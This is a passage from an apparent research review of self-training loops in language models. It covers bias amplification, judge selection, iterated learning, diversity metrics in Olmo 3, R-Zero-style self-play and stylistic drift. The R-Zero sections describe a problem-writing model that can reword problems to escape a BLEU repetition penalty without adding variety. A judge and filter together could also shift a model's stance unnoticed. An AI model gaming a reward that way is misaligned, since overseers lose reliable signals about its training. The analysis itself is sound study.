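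### When amplification stays small

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, argue that a feedback loop stays stable if the model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the training labels are "nurse". If the model always chooses the most likely label, it will label every woman a nurse, and the next model will learn from those labels. Choosing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would preserve the original ratio.

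They turn this into a limit. Let δ be the largest gap, averaged over training runs, between the bias of a newly trained model and the bias of its training data. If each round adds m human examples and k model examples to the existing data, then:

average amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

In the toy model, sharpening adds at most about 5 percentage points per round, so δ is 5 points. With 30% human data, (m + k)/m is 10/3, and the limit is about 17 points. The model's answers settle about 16.5 points above the human source, just under the limit.

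The experiments mostly followed this pattern. One used activities for which about 70% of the labelled people in a photo collection were women. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so δ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, it predicted "female" 97% of the time. For activities with mostly male labels, it came to predict "male" more often. In another experiment, on ordinary object recognition, δ was small and the bias rose by less than one point.

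A third experiment used GPT-2 to complete sentences and counted quotation marks, which often appeared in repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, which picks words partly at random, the average count rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When the model instead searched for the most likely continuation, the count rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the limit. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data brought the final count down to 0.8, because the model then reproduced the variety in that data. However, this training also made the model far worse at predicting new text.

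The best reason to doubt that self-training must amplify a model's leanings is that imitation training aims to match the data, and ordinary sampling roughly preserves that match. Nucleus sampling weakens the match, though, because it drops the least likely words. Srivastava found that this lowered word variety in all ten settings where it was tested.

Even with an excellent sampler, the limit applies only to the average over many runs, so a single run can still drift to unanimity. The limit also holds only if the prompts come from the same source every round. A model that writes its own instructions, as in *Self-Instruct*, could keep its answers to each question as balanced as those in its training data while writing more and more questions that invite support for the charge. A lexical filter on instructions would change that mix, but it would select questions by their wording, not by the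 answers they invite.

### Selection by a judge

A judge that selects the training data can make a minority view dominant, whereas drift favours no particular view and sharpening favours the one that is already most common. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses a loop in which the model writes several candidates, a judge picks one, and the next model trains on the picks.

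Suppose 30% of answers favour the charge, the model writes two candidates at a time, and the judge picks the favourable one 60% of the time when the two disagree. Both candidates are favourable 9% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. The share of favourable answers among the picks is therefore 9% + 0.6 × 42%, or about 34%. This share rises to 53% after five rounds and 76% after ten. It rises faster with more candidates. As their number grows, each round comes close to multiplying the odds of a favourable answer by 1.5 (the ratio of 60% to 40%), which would bring the share to 96% after ten rounds.

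Ferbach and colleagues prove that without human data the average reward (the score that the judge's choices reflect) keeps rising until all the output has the highest reward available at the start. They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same result as one such training run with the penalty set to 1/t, so each extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

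Repeated self-training removes variety in *reward*, but it may leave other variety in place. Answers that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. Suppose a judge rewards only warmth. If the model's answers for and against the driver charge are equally warm, every answer will become warm, which narrows the persona, but the split of opinion will stay the same. If answers in favour of the charge tend to be warmer, the same judge will also shift opinion towards the charge.

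The proof assumes a judge with fixed preferences and a model that fits the selected text perfectly. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to judges who disagree with one another and treats a reference distribution mixed into the training data as a stabiliser. In the original analysis, mixing in human data limits how far the model can move but doesn't cancel the shift.

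Many self-training loops use the model to judge its own outputs. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models criticise and revise their own work ten times, without retraining. When GPT-4 translated from Yoruba, it overrated its first attempts by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its tenth revisions by 14.6, although a human rater found no measurable improvement. The human check used one rater and only 50 examples at each stage. Still, a model that increasingly overrates its own writing is a poor safeguard against narrowing. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may favour text in their own style. If so, using a model's own scores to select training data would reinforce its persona.

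A lexical novelty filter also selects text, but for new wording. In Riis's text generators, publishing text that merely reflects existing patterns erases longer-range structure, while selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve it. That structure consists of word sequences, not opinions. When a filter and a judge are used together, the judge can shift the model's stance while the filter removes the stock phrases that would have made the shift easy to notice.

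Replacing the judge directly tests whether selection causes the shift. If it does, a judge with the opposite preference should reverse the shift, and one that picks at random should stop it. If the model's opinions keep moving the same way under the original judge and both replacements, selection isn't responsible. The same reasoning applies to DPO, where selection happens through the choice of preferred responses.

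### Convergence to the learner's prior

Cognitive scientists have studied chains of learners since before language models existed. In iterated learning, one learner sees some examples, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and writes new examples for the next learner. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed learners that follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to every hypothesis before seeing any examples, and updates those probabilities as examples come in.

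Suppose learners consider two hypotheses, that people favour the charge in 90% of their answers or that they oppose it in 90%. Each learner starts by giving the first hypothesis a probability of 60%, sees one answer, updates, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and writes one answer for the next learner. If the chain starts with a learner that holds the opposing hypothesis, the chance that a learner picks the favourable one is 22% after one round, 45% after three and 59% after ten. It approaches the prior of 60%, and would do so from any starting point, because every learner applies the same prior and the influence of the initial examples fades after the first few learners.

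In this example, iterated learning widened opinion from 100% opposition to a 60–40 split. Convergence to the prior narrows a model's views only if its prior is narrower than its starting data.

The result changes if each learner picks the likeliest hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If the prior is raised to 95%, a learner that sees an opposing answer still considers the favourable hypothesis 68% likely, so every learner picks it and the other hypothesis disappears in one round. But with the original prior of 60%, one opposing answer makes the opposing hypothesis 86% likely. Learners then follow the last answer they saw, and the two hypotheses are equally common in the long run. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for such learners depends on both the prior and the information that passes between them.

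Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to language models and reach a stronger conclusion. They assume that each model settles on its likeliest hypothesis, and they argue that a long chain converges on one that the prior favours most, so a good hypothesis disappears even if its prior is only slightly lower. The example with a 60% prior suggests that this convergence isn't guaranteed when each answer reveals a lot about the hypothesis behind it. Their experiments with GPT-4 and other models supported the predicted trends, in tasks such as working out which objects switch on a light. In that task, the models learned from examples in their prompts, without any change to their weights. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses similar chains of prompts to find out what a model's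 priors are.

For a language model, the prior covers everything that makes some patterns easier to learn than others, including its pretraining. A restart design fits the theory fairly well because every round begins with the same prior, but a continuing design does not fit well because each round begins with the model the previous round produced.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, used a restart design to test predictions from iterated learning on two seven-billion-parameter models. They scored how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. When training started from ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it started from artificially regular text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. A shared prior would produce similar endpoints like these,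 but general damage to the writing could also explain them.

Guo and colleagues also compared filters. Keeping the best 70% of the text sustained the consistency, but keeping a random 70% did not. Another model scored the text on whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary was faithful to it. Ren and colleagues' theory explains the difference between the filters, since a filter can rule out only hypotheses that fail its test. A hypothesis such as "always favour the charge" easily passes a lexical novelty filter, as long as the model can keep finding new ways to express it.

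Starting two loops from opposite datasets would distinguish convergence to the prior from sharpening. If the loops converge to the prior, one that starts with 90% support and one that starts with 90% opposition should end up with the same split. If they stay far apart after many rounds, either the prior is weak or the loop copies its data too closely for the prior to have much effect by then.

### Models that train on one another

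Most iterated-learning research assumes identical learners, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes what happens when learners have different biases as an open question. The question matters in practice because developers often train one model on another's output.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent a group of models as a network. Each model learns from its own human data and from a weighted mix of text by the others. If the exchange is symmetrical and every model fits its data perfectly, they show that:

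variety between models ≤ variety between their human sources / (1 + λμ)²

Here λ is the weight of synthetic data relative to human data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. Variety means the variance of the models' average outputs.

Suppose one model's human sources favour the charge 90% of the time and another's favour it 10% of the time. Half of each model's training data is human, and the other half comes equally from the two models. Both λ and μ are then 1, so the variance between the models falls to a quarter of its original value. The first model settles at 70% support and the second at 30%. Training on one another's output can therefore make models more alike while making each model's own answers more varied.

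Mixing can still endanger rare views. If a view appears in 2% of one model's answers and none of another's, it will appear in about 1% of the answers from a new model trained on equal amounts of text from both. Gilestro compares this to an old theory of heredity in which offspring were an average of their parents, so every cross diluted a rare trait. The view's average share across the group hasn't changed, but a view at 1% is more likely to disappear by chance than one at 2%.

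Networks of models can also become unstable. Wei and colleagues give each model an amplification factor, which describes how strongly retraining magnifies a small disturbance in the text it receives. Their stability guarantee holds only if a disturbance shrinks as it travels around every closed loop in the network.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on simple artificial data and on image generators trained on different kinds of picture, such as cats and deer or horses and ships. More synthetic data and denser connections between generators generally made them more alike. Isolated generators, whose only synthetic data was their own output, did not become more alike as the synthetic share rose, but the researchers attribute this to instability rather than useful variety.

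## Can wording stay varied while content narrows?

Two studies from 2026 found that a model's wording can stay varied, or even become more varied, while its content narrows. One compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. The other followed a self-training loop that penalised repeated wording. Neither counted how many answers fell on each side of an issue, so they give only indirect evidence on whether opinions narrow.

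### Olmo 3 before and after post-training

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. They tested 13 copies, each with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed.

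All the copies were trained from one base model. The Think models first imitated about 2.3 million worked examples by two other reasoning models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and went through the same kinds of training, but their examples came from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers compared only the final answers.

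Averaged over the tasks, the embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. But EAD, which measures wording variety adjusted for length, rose from an average of 0.42 to 0.58 in both. The gap was widest on stories and on PRISM, a set of user prompts that the researchers chose to represent contested topics.

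| Task | Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stories | Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| PRISM | EAD | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| PRISM | Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| PRISM | NLI diversity | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The final Think model's wording was less varied than the base model's, as measured by EAD, on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, two of programming problems and one of news summaries. On those tasks, a falling wording score would have been some warning that the answers were becoming more alike.

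Most of the Think models' loss came from imitation, which removed 62% of the base model's embedding distance. The first Instruct model was 38% below the base, and DPO then removed another 23 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, because Think's came from two related teachers and covered a narrow range. That is plausible, but Instruct also started from a model that had already narrowed. Instruct's broader examples only delayed the loss, since it ended with 34% of the base model's variety, compared with 38% for Think. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average but were much less accurate.

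Researchers also find narrowing when they label the content of stories instead of comparing embeddings. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and labelled features such as the location. The labels had much lower entropy for instruction-tuned models than for base models, so the instruction-tuned models' stories varied less in content.

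*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) found a similar difference between variety in wording and variety in meaning. It tested hybrid models that took their early layers from a post-trained model and the rest from its base model. On many tasks, some hybrids had more varied wording than either original model, while their semantic diversity generally fell between the two.

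### Was the base model repeating itself?

The rise in EAD from 0.23 to 0.80 may not reflect a much richer vocabulary, because the base model's score is suspiciously low. EAD here is an average over sequences of one to five tokens. If no sequence of four or five tokens recurred in a set of 16 stories, those two lengths alone would bring the average to at least 0.4. A score of 0.23 therefore suggests that the base model often reused long sequences.

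The reuse probably happened within individual stories. If it had happened across the 16 stories, their embeddings would have been close together, but they were far apart. Base models can get stuck repeating a phrase, and these models could generate up to 32,768 tokens. Some of the rise in EAD probably reflects fewer of these loops rather than more inventive phrasing, although the study doesn't report how many there were.

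The sampling temperature explains only a little of the base model's low score. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At that setting, its EAD rose to 0.36 on stories and 0.38 on PRISM, still about half of Think's scores. Across all tasks, the lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11%, which is too little to account for the narrowing after post-training.

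EAD can rise without any narrowing of content, as it did in the RL-Zero models. Their scores on stories were between 0.29 and 0.40, above the base model's 0.23, while their embedding distances stayed within 0.02 of the base model's. EAD also rose for the Think and Instruct models, whose stories had become much more alike, so a developer cannot tell from a rise in EAD alone whether content has narrowed.

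*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that wording measures can detect this kind of narrowing. It collected 50 answers per prompt from models at successive stages of training, and both the wording measures and the embeddings showed the answers converging. When a prompt's answers repeated more words, their embeddings tended to be more similar, with a median correlation of 0.71 to 0.78 depending on the model. The correlation was weaker for measures that require longer exact matches. The study used a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens, which would both reduce looping and may explain why its base models didn't start with the artificially low wording scores seen in Olmo 3.

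### How much of the lost variety was mistakes?

Some of the base model's variety came from wrong answers, which Karouzos and colleagues could exclude on six tasks with checkable results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the drop remained after wrong answers were excluded.

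The researchers estimate that removing errors explains 57% to 64% of the narrowing for mathematics, 83% on a test of following instructions about format, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. These figures are rough because they depend on how the calculation averages over prompts, but the share still varies widely between tasks.

PRISM has no answer key, so that calculation isn't possible there. A judge model preferred the final Think model's answers to the base model's 94% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably rambling or irrelevant text. Bad text can inflate embedding distance. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) trained models to produce more diverse output, but they became incoherent and began repeating nonsense words that differed from run to run, which increased the distance between runs.

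### Did the answers to contested questions agree?

On PRISM, embedding distance was 78% lower for both final models than for the base model. By the Vendi Score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to 4.6 completely different ones, while 16 from either final model were equivalent to 1.6. Without the NLI scores, these drops would look like strong evidence that the final models had settled on one view of each question.

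An NLI diversity of 1.09 means that contradiction between the base model's answers was, on average, 9 percentage points more probable than entailment. The gap was 4 points for Think, even though its answers had become very similar by other measures. For Instruct, entailment was 5 points more probable than contradiction. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that Instruct's answers had converged in stance as well as in form.

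The NLI score supports a weaker conclusion because, at 0.95, it is almost neutral. The answers could take the same side for different reasons, or they could be split between sides. On WildBench, another set of real users' requests, Instruct's embedding distance was 65% lower than the base model's, but its NLI diversity was almost the same (1.05 compared with 1.06).

Post-training could also pull embeddings together by giving every answer the same layout, opening and tone. That would narrow the persona, which matters too, but the split of opinion might not have changed. Labelling each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing would have shown whether it had. The study also doesn't show what a novelty filter would do over repeated rounds, because it tested neither a filter nor a self-training loop, and the examples that Think imitated came from other models.

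### A penalty for repeated wording

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined repeated self-training with a rule against similar wording. They started with two copies of one base model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the Solver, learns to solve them. Each round has three steps:

1. The Challenger writes problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger for problems on which the Solver's most common answer appears about half the time, a sign that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard.
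2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and treats the most common answer as correct.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the Solver to give those answers.

Without a further rule, the Challenger could write the same suitable problem again and again. The program therefore compares every pair of problems in a batch using BLEU, which measures how many of one text's sequences of one to four words also occur in the other. It groups problems whose distance, 1 − BLEU, is below 0.5. The reward for a problem is then:

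reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − (problems in its group / problems in the batch)

Here p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one, and a negative result counts as zero. Huang and colleagues write that they could have used any similarity measure and chose BLEU because it is fast. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a later paper on self-training, uses the same penalty.

Suppose 30 problems in a batch of 100 set the same task, and the Solver's answers agree half the time on each. If BLEU puts them all in one group, each gets a reward of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If their wording differs enough to form ten groups of three, each gets 0.97. Rewording the task recovers nearly all of the lost reward, but the 30 problems still give the Solver practice at only one task.

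This penalty gives a model a stronger push to vary its wording than the filter in *Self-Instruct* does. That filter discards a repetitive instruction, but the model that wrote it doesn't change until the next training run, if there is one. R-Zero trains the Challenger on the penalty, so the Challenger can learn to reword problems instead of inventing new ones.

The penalty still raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven mathematics tests, from 45.76 without it to 49.07 with it. But when Huang and colleagues ran more rounds on models of different sizes, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse after the first round, and the largest, with four billion, after the third.

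### Different words, same problem

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain the decline by what they call the diversity illusion. Over R-Zero's rounds, the problems increasingly needed the same solution methods as one another and as problems from earlier rounds, even though a steadily falling repetition penalty suggested that they were becoming more varied.

They trace this to two flaws in the penalty. It compares problems only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to an old problem in a later round without being penalized. They call this the local diversity illusion. The penalty also compares words, while the Solver's progress depends on the skills it practises. Many different texts can call for the same skill, so the number of texts can grow while the number of skills shrinks, which they call the surface diversity illusion.

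Two problems can be worded differently and still be solved the same way. The first is to count the ways to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that no neighbours match. The second has the same rule, but a mayor chooses from ten colours for 20 numbered houses. In both, the first house can be any colour and each later house can be any colour except the previous house's, which gives 3 × 2⁹ ways for the first problem and 10 × 9¹⁹ for the second. The stories share so few phrases that they would count as different under BLEU.

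Some of the other examples fit the surface illusion less well. One is a problem, worded three ways, about how many arrangements of the letters in "MATHEMATICS" keep the vowels apart. The first two versions have a BLEU score of about 0.7, so their distance is about 0.3 and R-Zero would group them if they were in the same batch. The same is true of three divisibility problems that differ only in their numbers. According to the paper, the versions of the "MATHEMATICS" problem came from different rounds, so they are better examples of the local illusion.

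Li, He and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare new problems with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. It marked 71% of R-Zero's problems as duplicates at first and 84% by the end. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers told GPT-4o to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count problems that used the same technique as duplicates. Matches also become easier to find as the store of earlier problems grows each round. But under the same conditions, the share fell from 59% to 53% for their own method, so the growing store can't fully explain R-Zero's rise.

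Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Questioning the Questions* that BLEU misses repetition. They had GPT-5.6-Sol sort samples of 200 training problems by mathematical task. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in R-Zero's first round and 69% in the fifth. BLEU split the largest type in the fifth round into 22 groups, so each problem of that type received only a fraction of the penalty it should have.

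In much the same way, many differently worded arguments about the driver charge can support one position, so a BLEU penalty would reward a model for finding new ways to express that position. R-Zero and R-Diverse therefore closely match the structure of hidden narrowing, with a wording rule, repeated rounds and a loss the rule doesn't detect. But they measured mathematical skills, not values. The narrowing was also in the questions the model wrote, whereas the range of opinions could narrow in the answers even if the questions stayed varied.

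### Comparing solutions instead of words

R-Diverse replaces BLEU with a comparison of solution methods. For every problem, a separate programming model writes a short program to solve it. The program takes the problem's numbers as inputs and uses neutral names such as x and y. An embedding model then compares the programs.

For example, one problem is to find the number of rabbits on a farm whose chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. The program solves x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94 to get y = 12 rabbits. A problem about motorcycles and cars, with vehicles and wheels instead of heads and legs, would produce the same program with different inputs. The new penalty could then count the two problems as repetition.

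R-Diverse also stores problems from earlier rounds. It penalises a new problem that is too close to any one of them or to all of them on average, and it mixes old problems into the Solver's training so that the Solver can still solve them.

With these changes, R-Diverse raised the same Qwen3 model's average on the mathematics tests from 42.58 before any self-training to 52.59 after five rounds. After three rounds, it led R-Zero by only 1.6 points, 50.68 to 49.07. By the fifth round, R-Zero had fallen to 42.9, almost back to its starting level, and the lead had grown to nearly ten points.

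Both changes contributed. The final score was 50.50 without the comparison of solution methods and 49.88 without the penalty for resembling earlier problems. Also removing the reuse of old problems in training lowered it to 49.62. Comparing new problems with those from earlier rounds may therefore matter at least as much as comparing more than their wording. Novelty filters on a growing pool, such as the one in *Self-Instruct*, already compare new items with earlier ones.

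There is no obvious way to write a program that represents an opinion. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not extend to subjects that are hard to formalise. A stance label could serve a similar purpose, but a classifier would have to assign it and would make some errors.

### Did repetition cause the decline?

Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description. R-Diverse's best score over five rounds was 49.82, and R-Zero's was 49.10. Two of R-Zero's creators worked on this comparison, and the team was also promoting its own new method, R-Quest. Still, the 0.7-point gap is reason to doubt the larger lead reported in the original paper.

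They also identified another cause of R-Zero's decline. Many of its problems had no valid answer because they contradicted themselves or left out information. The mayor's problem, for example, asks for a unique colour for each of 20 houses but provides only ten colours. In samples of R-Zero's problems, the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The check on the Solver's answers, which is meant to keep problems of moderate difficulty, made this worse because flawed problems also produce mixed answers. Only about 28% of the problems that passed were valid.

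To test whether invalid problems hurt performance, the researchers trained the Solver on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. One version contained 507 invalid problems, and the other contained repaired versions of them. The Solver's final score was 46.54 with the invalid problems and 49.91 with the repaired ones. Invalid problems can therefore lower performance even when the variety of topics stays about the same.

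R-Quest addresses both causes. It trains the Solver to reject invalid problems and has a frozen copy of the base model compare each new problem with eight others from the same batch to see whether any pose the same task. The full method scored 51.64. Removing the novelty check lowered this to 51.02, while removing the validity check lowered it to 50.27. Over ten rounds, performance collapsed without the validity check but declined only mildly without the novelty check. Repetition did some harm, but it was probably not the main reason R-Zero got worse.

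Stricter control of repetition didn't help either. When the researchers compared each problem with 16 others instead of eight, the five most common types fell from 30% to 17% of the fourth round's problems, but the Solver did worse in every round. They suggest that the stricter rule also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the Solver could still have learned from.

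## What happens to style over repeated rounds?

Style is easier to track than opinion over repeated rounds of self-training, because researchers can count connecting words, question marks and passive verbs without deciding what a text argues. Several experiments using such counts on small models suggest that a model's style can become more pronounced while some measures of word variety improve.

### Early evidence of a loss

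Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on human-written stories. The trained model then wrote its own version of the dataset, and they trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on that version. They repeated this until they had six models, only the first of which was trained on the human stories. They did the same with news summaries and scientific abstracts.

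| Stories by | Distinct-3 | Variety of sentence structure | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% |
| First model | 44.2% | 4.2% | 41.4% |
| Sixth model | 38.6% | 2.0% | 42.5% |

Variety in wording fell most before any self-training, when the first model replaced the human writers. Over the next five rounds, sentence structure lost more than half its variety, while the embedding distance hardly changed. This is nearly the reverse of hidden narrowing, because the form narrowed and the content apparently didn't. But the stories also became less coherent, which can keep embedding distances high, and the researchers didn't measure stance.

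The scientific abstracts show how a habit can grow. Real abstracts in the dataset often link to code or data. After a few rounds, the models added such links repeatedly. One abstract by the fifth model has five, although the human abstract of the same paper has none.

Guo and colleagues sampled at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7, which make a model favour its most likely words, so some loss of variety was to be expected. Removing the fifth of the texts that a grammar model rated least acceptable made the loss worse, probably because such filters favour ordinary phrasing. Adding fresh human stories, which made up about a fifth of each later round's training data, slowed the loss only slightly.

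### More connectives, fewer questions

A single score for sentence structure doesn't show which constructions a model stops using. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features of style in text from five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,000 texts, trained on them with no filter and no human writing mixed in, and then wrote the next 3,000. Each round of training continued from the previous round's weights. Liu compared eleven generations of text, numbered 0 to 10.

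The table shows some of the changes in GPT-2, the smallest model. Discourse markers are connecting words such as "however" and "moreover", and hedges are words such as "perhaps".

| Feature | Depth | Change by generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges | 0 | +44% |
| Em dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
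| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

The text began to read like a cautious essay. One sentence from generation 10 begins "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps", and continues with others who remain hesitant. Yet the usual measures of complexity improved. The average type-token ratio in 100-word windows rose from 89% to 98%, words became longer, and the grammatical trees of sentences became 45% deeper on average.

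Most of the change in style came early, and the style then settled at a new level. Discourse markers had more than doubled by generation 4, peaked around generation 6 and then declined slightly. Hedges fell from 63% to 44% above their starting level, and passives partly recovered.

Liu's prompts explain part of the pattern. All 32 were openings of declarative sentences, which make essays more likely and questions and exclamations less likely. The fall in question marks may therefore reflect a drift towards one genre more than a loss of grammar.

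### Does grammatical depth explain the pattern?

Liu explains the changes with the structural depth hypothesis, which predicts that a feature declines faster the more nested grammatical relations it needs. A writer can add "perhaps" to almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. Liu gives a regular past tense a depth of 1, a question or a passive a depth of 2, and a subjunctive such as "if she were mayor" a depth of 3.

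The proposed mechanism is that errors compound. If a model makes each grammatical choice correctly 90% of the time, it completes a construction that needs one choice 90% of the time and a construction that needs three choices 73% of the time. The next model is trained on fewer of the deeper constructions and produces fewer still. Surface markers avoid this compounding. Liu argues that random sampling also favors them, producing them much more often than always choosing the most likely word does.

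Across all five models, the rank correlation between a feature's depth and its rate of decline was 0.54, where 1 would mean that deeper features always declined faster. A feature's original frequency was a weaker predictor, at 0.23. This suggests that rarity alone does not determine what a model loses, at least for these features.

The correlation for GPT-2 alone was much weaker, at 0.37 (p = 0.14). Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds gave only 0.09 to 0.18. With 17 features, a test on a single model has little statistical power, and the correlation was significant in each of the other four models.

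As a control, Liu repeated the GPT-2 experiment with fresh human text in place of the model's own. The correlation was 0.04, and no feature's trend exceeded about 5% per round. This is decent evidence that further training alone doesn't cause large shifts in style. It is weaker evidence for the depth hypothesis, because Liu ran the control only on GPT-2, and the correlations in the three reruns were closer to 0.04 than to the original 0.37.

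The loss of complex grammar also looks less general when the other models are considered. The table gives the average change in each feature group for four of the five models.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

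Surface markers grew in all four models, but depth-2 features fell sharply only in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, the average change in depth-2 features is high because parentheses rose by 723% as the model's output came to resemble forum posts. Without parentheses, the average is a 12% rise. The depth-3 group contains only the subjunctive. Even in GPT-2, the number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by a third, perhaps partly because the sentences got longer.

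Some of the depth labels are also debatable. Liu gives irregular past tenses such as "went" a depth of 2 and regular ones such as "walked" a depth of 1, because irregular verbs appeared more often in embedded positions. The pooled correlation remained significant when the irregular verbs were moved to depth 1. But the contrast between the two kinds of verb, one of Liu's most striking examples, depends on the depth-2 label.

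The mechanism has less support than the correlation. Low probability explains why a construction is rare but not why it becomes rarer, since a model that copied its training text faithfully would keep it equally rare. A sampler that favours likely words could make it rarer, but GPT-2 wrote more than twice as many passives when it always chose the most likely word as when it sampled, so such a sampler should have made passives more common.

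The growth of surface markers also depended on the sampling settings. In the main run, at temperature 0.9, they had already risen by an average of 27% by generation 4. In a shorter GPT-2 run at temperature 1, with no restriction on which words the model could choose, surface markers as a group fell by about 11%. Depth-2 features still declined faster in that run, falling by 27%.

### Fewer words, used more evenly

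A text can use fewer different words but use them more evenly, so one measure of variety can fall while another rises. Srivastava separates these changes with Rényi entropy, the family of measures that also underlies the adjustable Vendi Score. If each word i makes up a share pᵢ of a text, its entropy of order α is:

H(α) = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Orders 1 and infinity are limits of this formula. Low orders are sensitive to rare words and high orders to common ones. Suppose one 16-word text contains "the" eight times and eight other words once each, while a second contains eight words twice each.

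| Order | What it reflects | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of different words | 3.17 bits | 3 bits |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | Spread across all words | 2.5 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 (collision entropy) | Chance that two random words match | 1.83 bits | 3 bits |
| Infinity (min-entropy) | Share of the most common word | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The second text has one fewer distinct word, so it scores lower at order 0. It scores higher at every other order because no word dominates it.

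Srivastava's nine-round GPT-2 runs generated their training text at different temperatures, but the final measurements all used the same sampling settings. The temperature at which a loss of diversity became a gain depended on the order of the entropy used to measure it. It was 0.927 for min-entropy, 0.962 for collision entropy, 0.997 for Shannon entropy and 1.035 for the number of different words. The ranking was the same in a second set of five training runs.

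Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 falls between the first and last of these points. At that temperature, the number of different words in 13,000 words of output fell by 24%, but collision entropy rose by 0.91 bits, which corresponds to an increase of almost 90% in the model's effective vocabulary. The model also became much worse at predicting real prose, as its perplexity on an Austen novel it hadn't trained on rose to 3.8 times its earlier value.

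The apparent gain came from the most common words. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%, and the ten words that had been most common, all function words, accounted for the whole rise in collision entropy. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from the texts, all four entropies fell, so the words that carry most of the content had become less varied.

The result also depends on how much text is measured. The self-trained model used more distinct words than the original on average in samples of up to 2,000 words, but fewer in samples of 3,000 words or more. Srivastava's runs reproduced the rise that Liu had seen, with the type-token ratio in 100-word windows going from 0.75 to 0.84. Over the full samples of at least 48,000 words, the number of distinct words the same models used fell by 43%. Someone checking only single answers could therefore see an improvement while the collection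 as a whole lost vocabulary.

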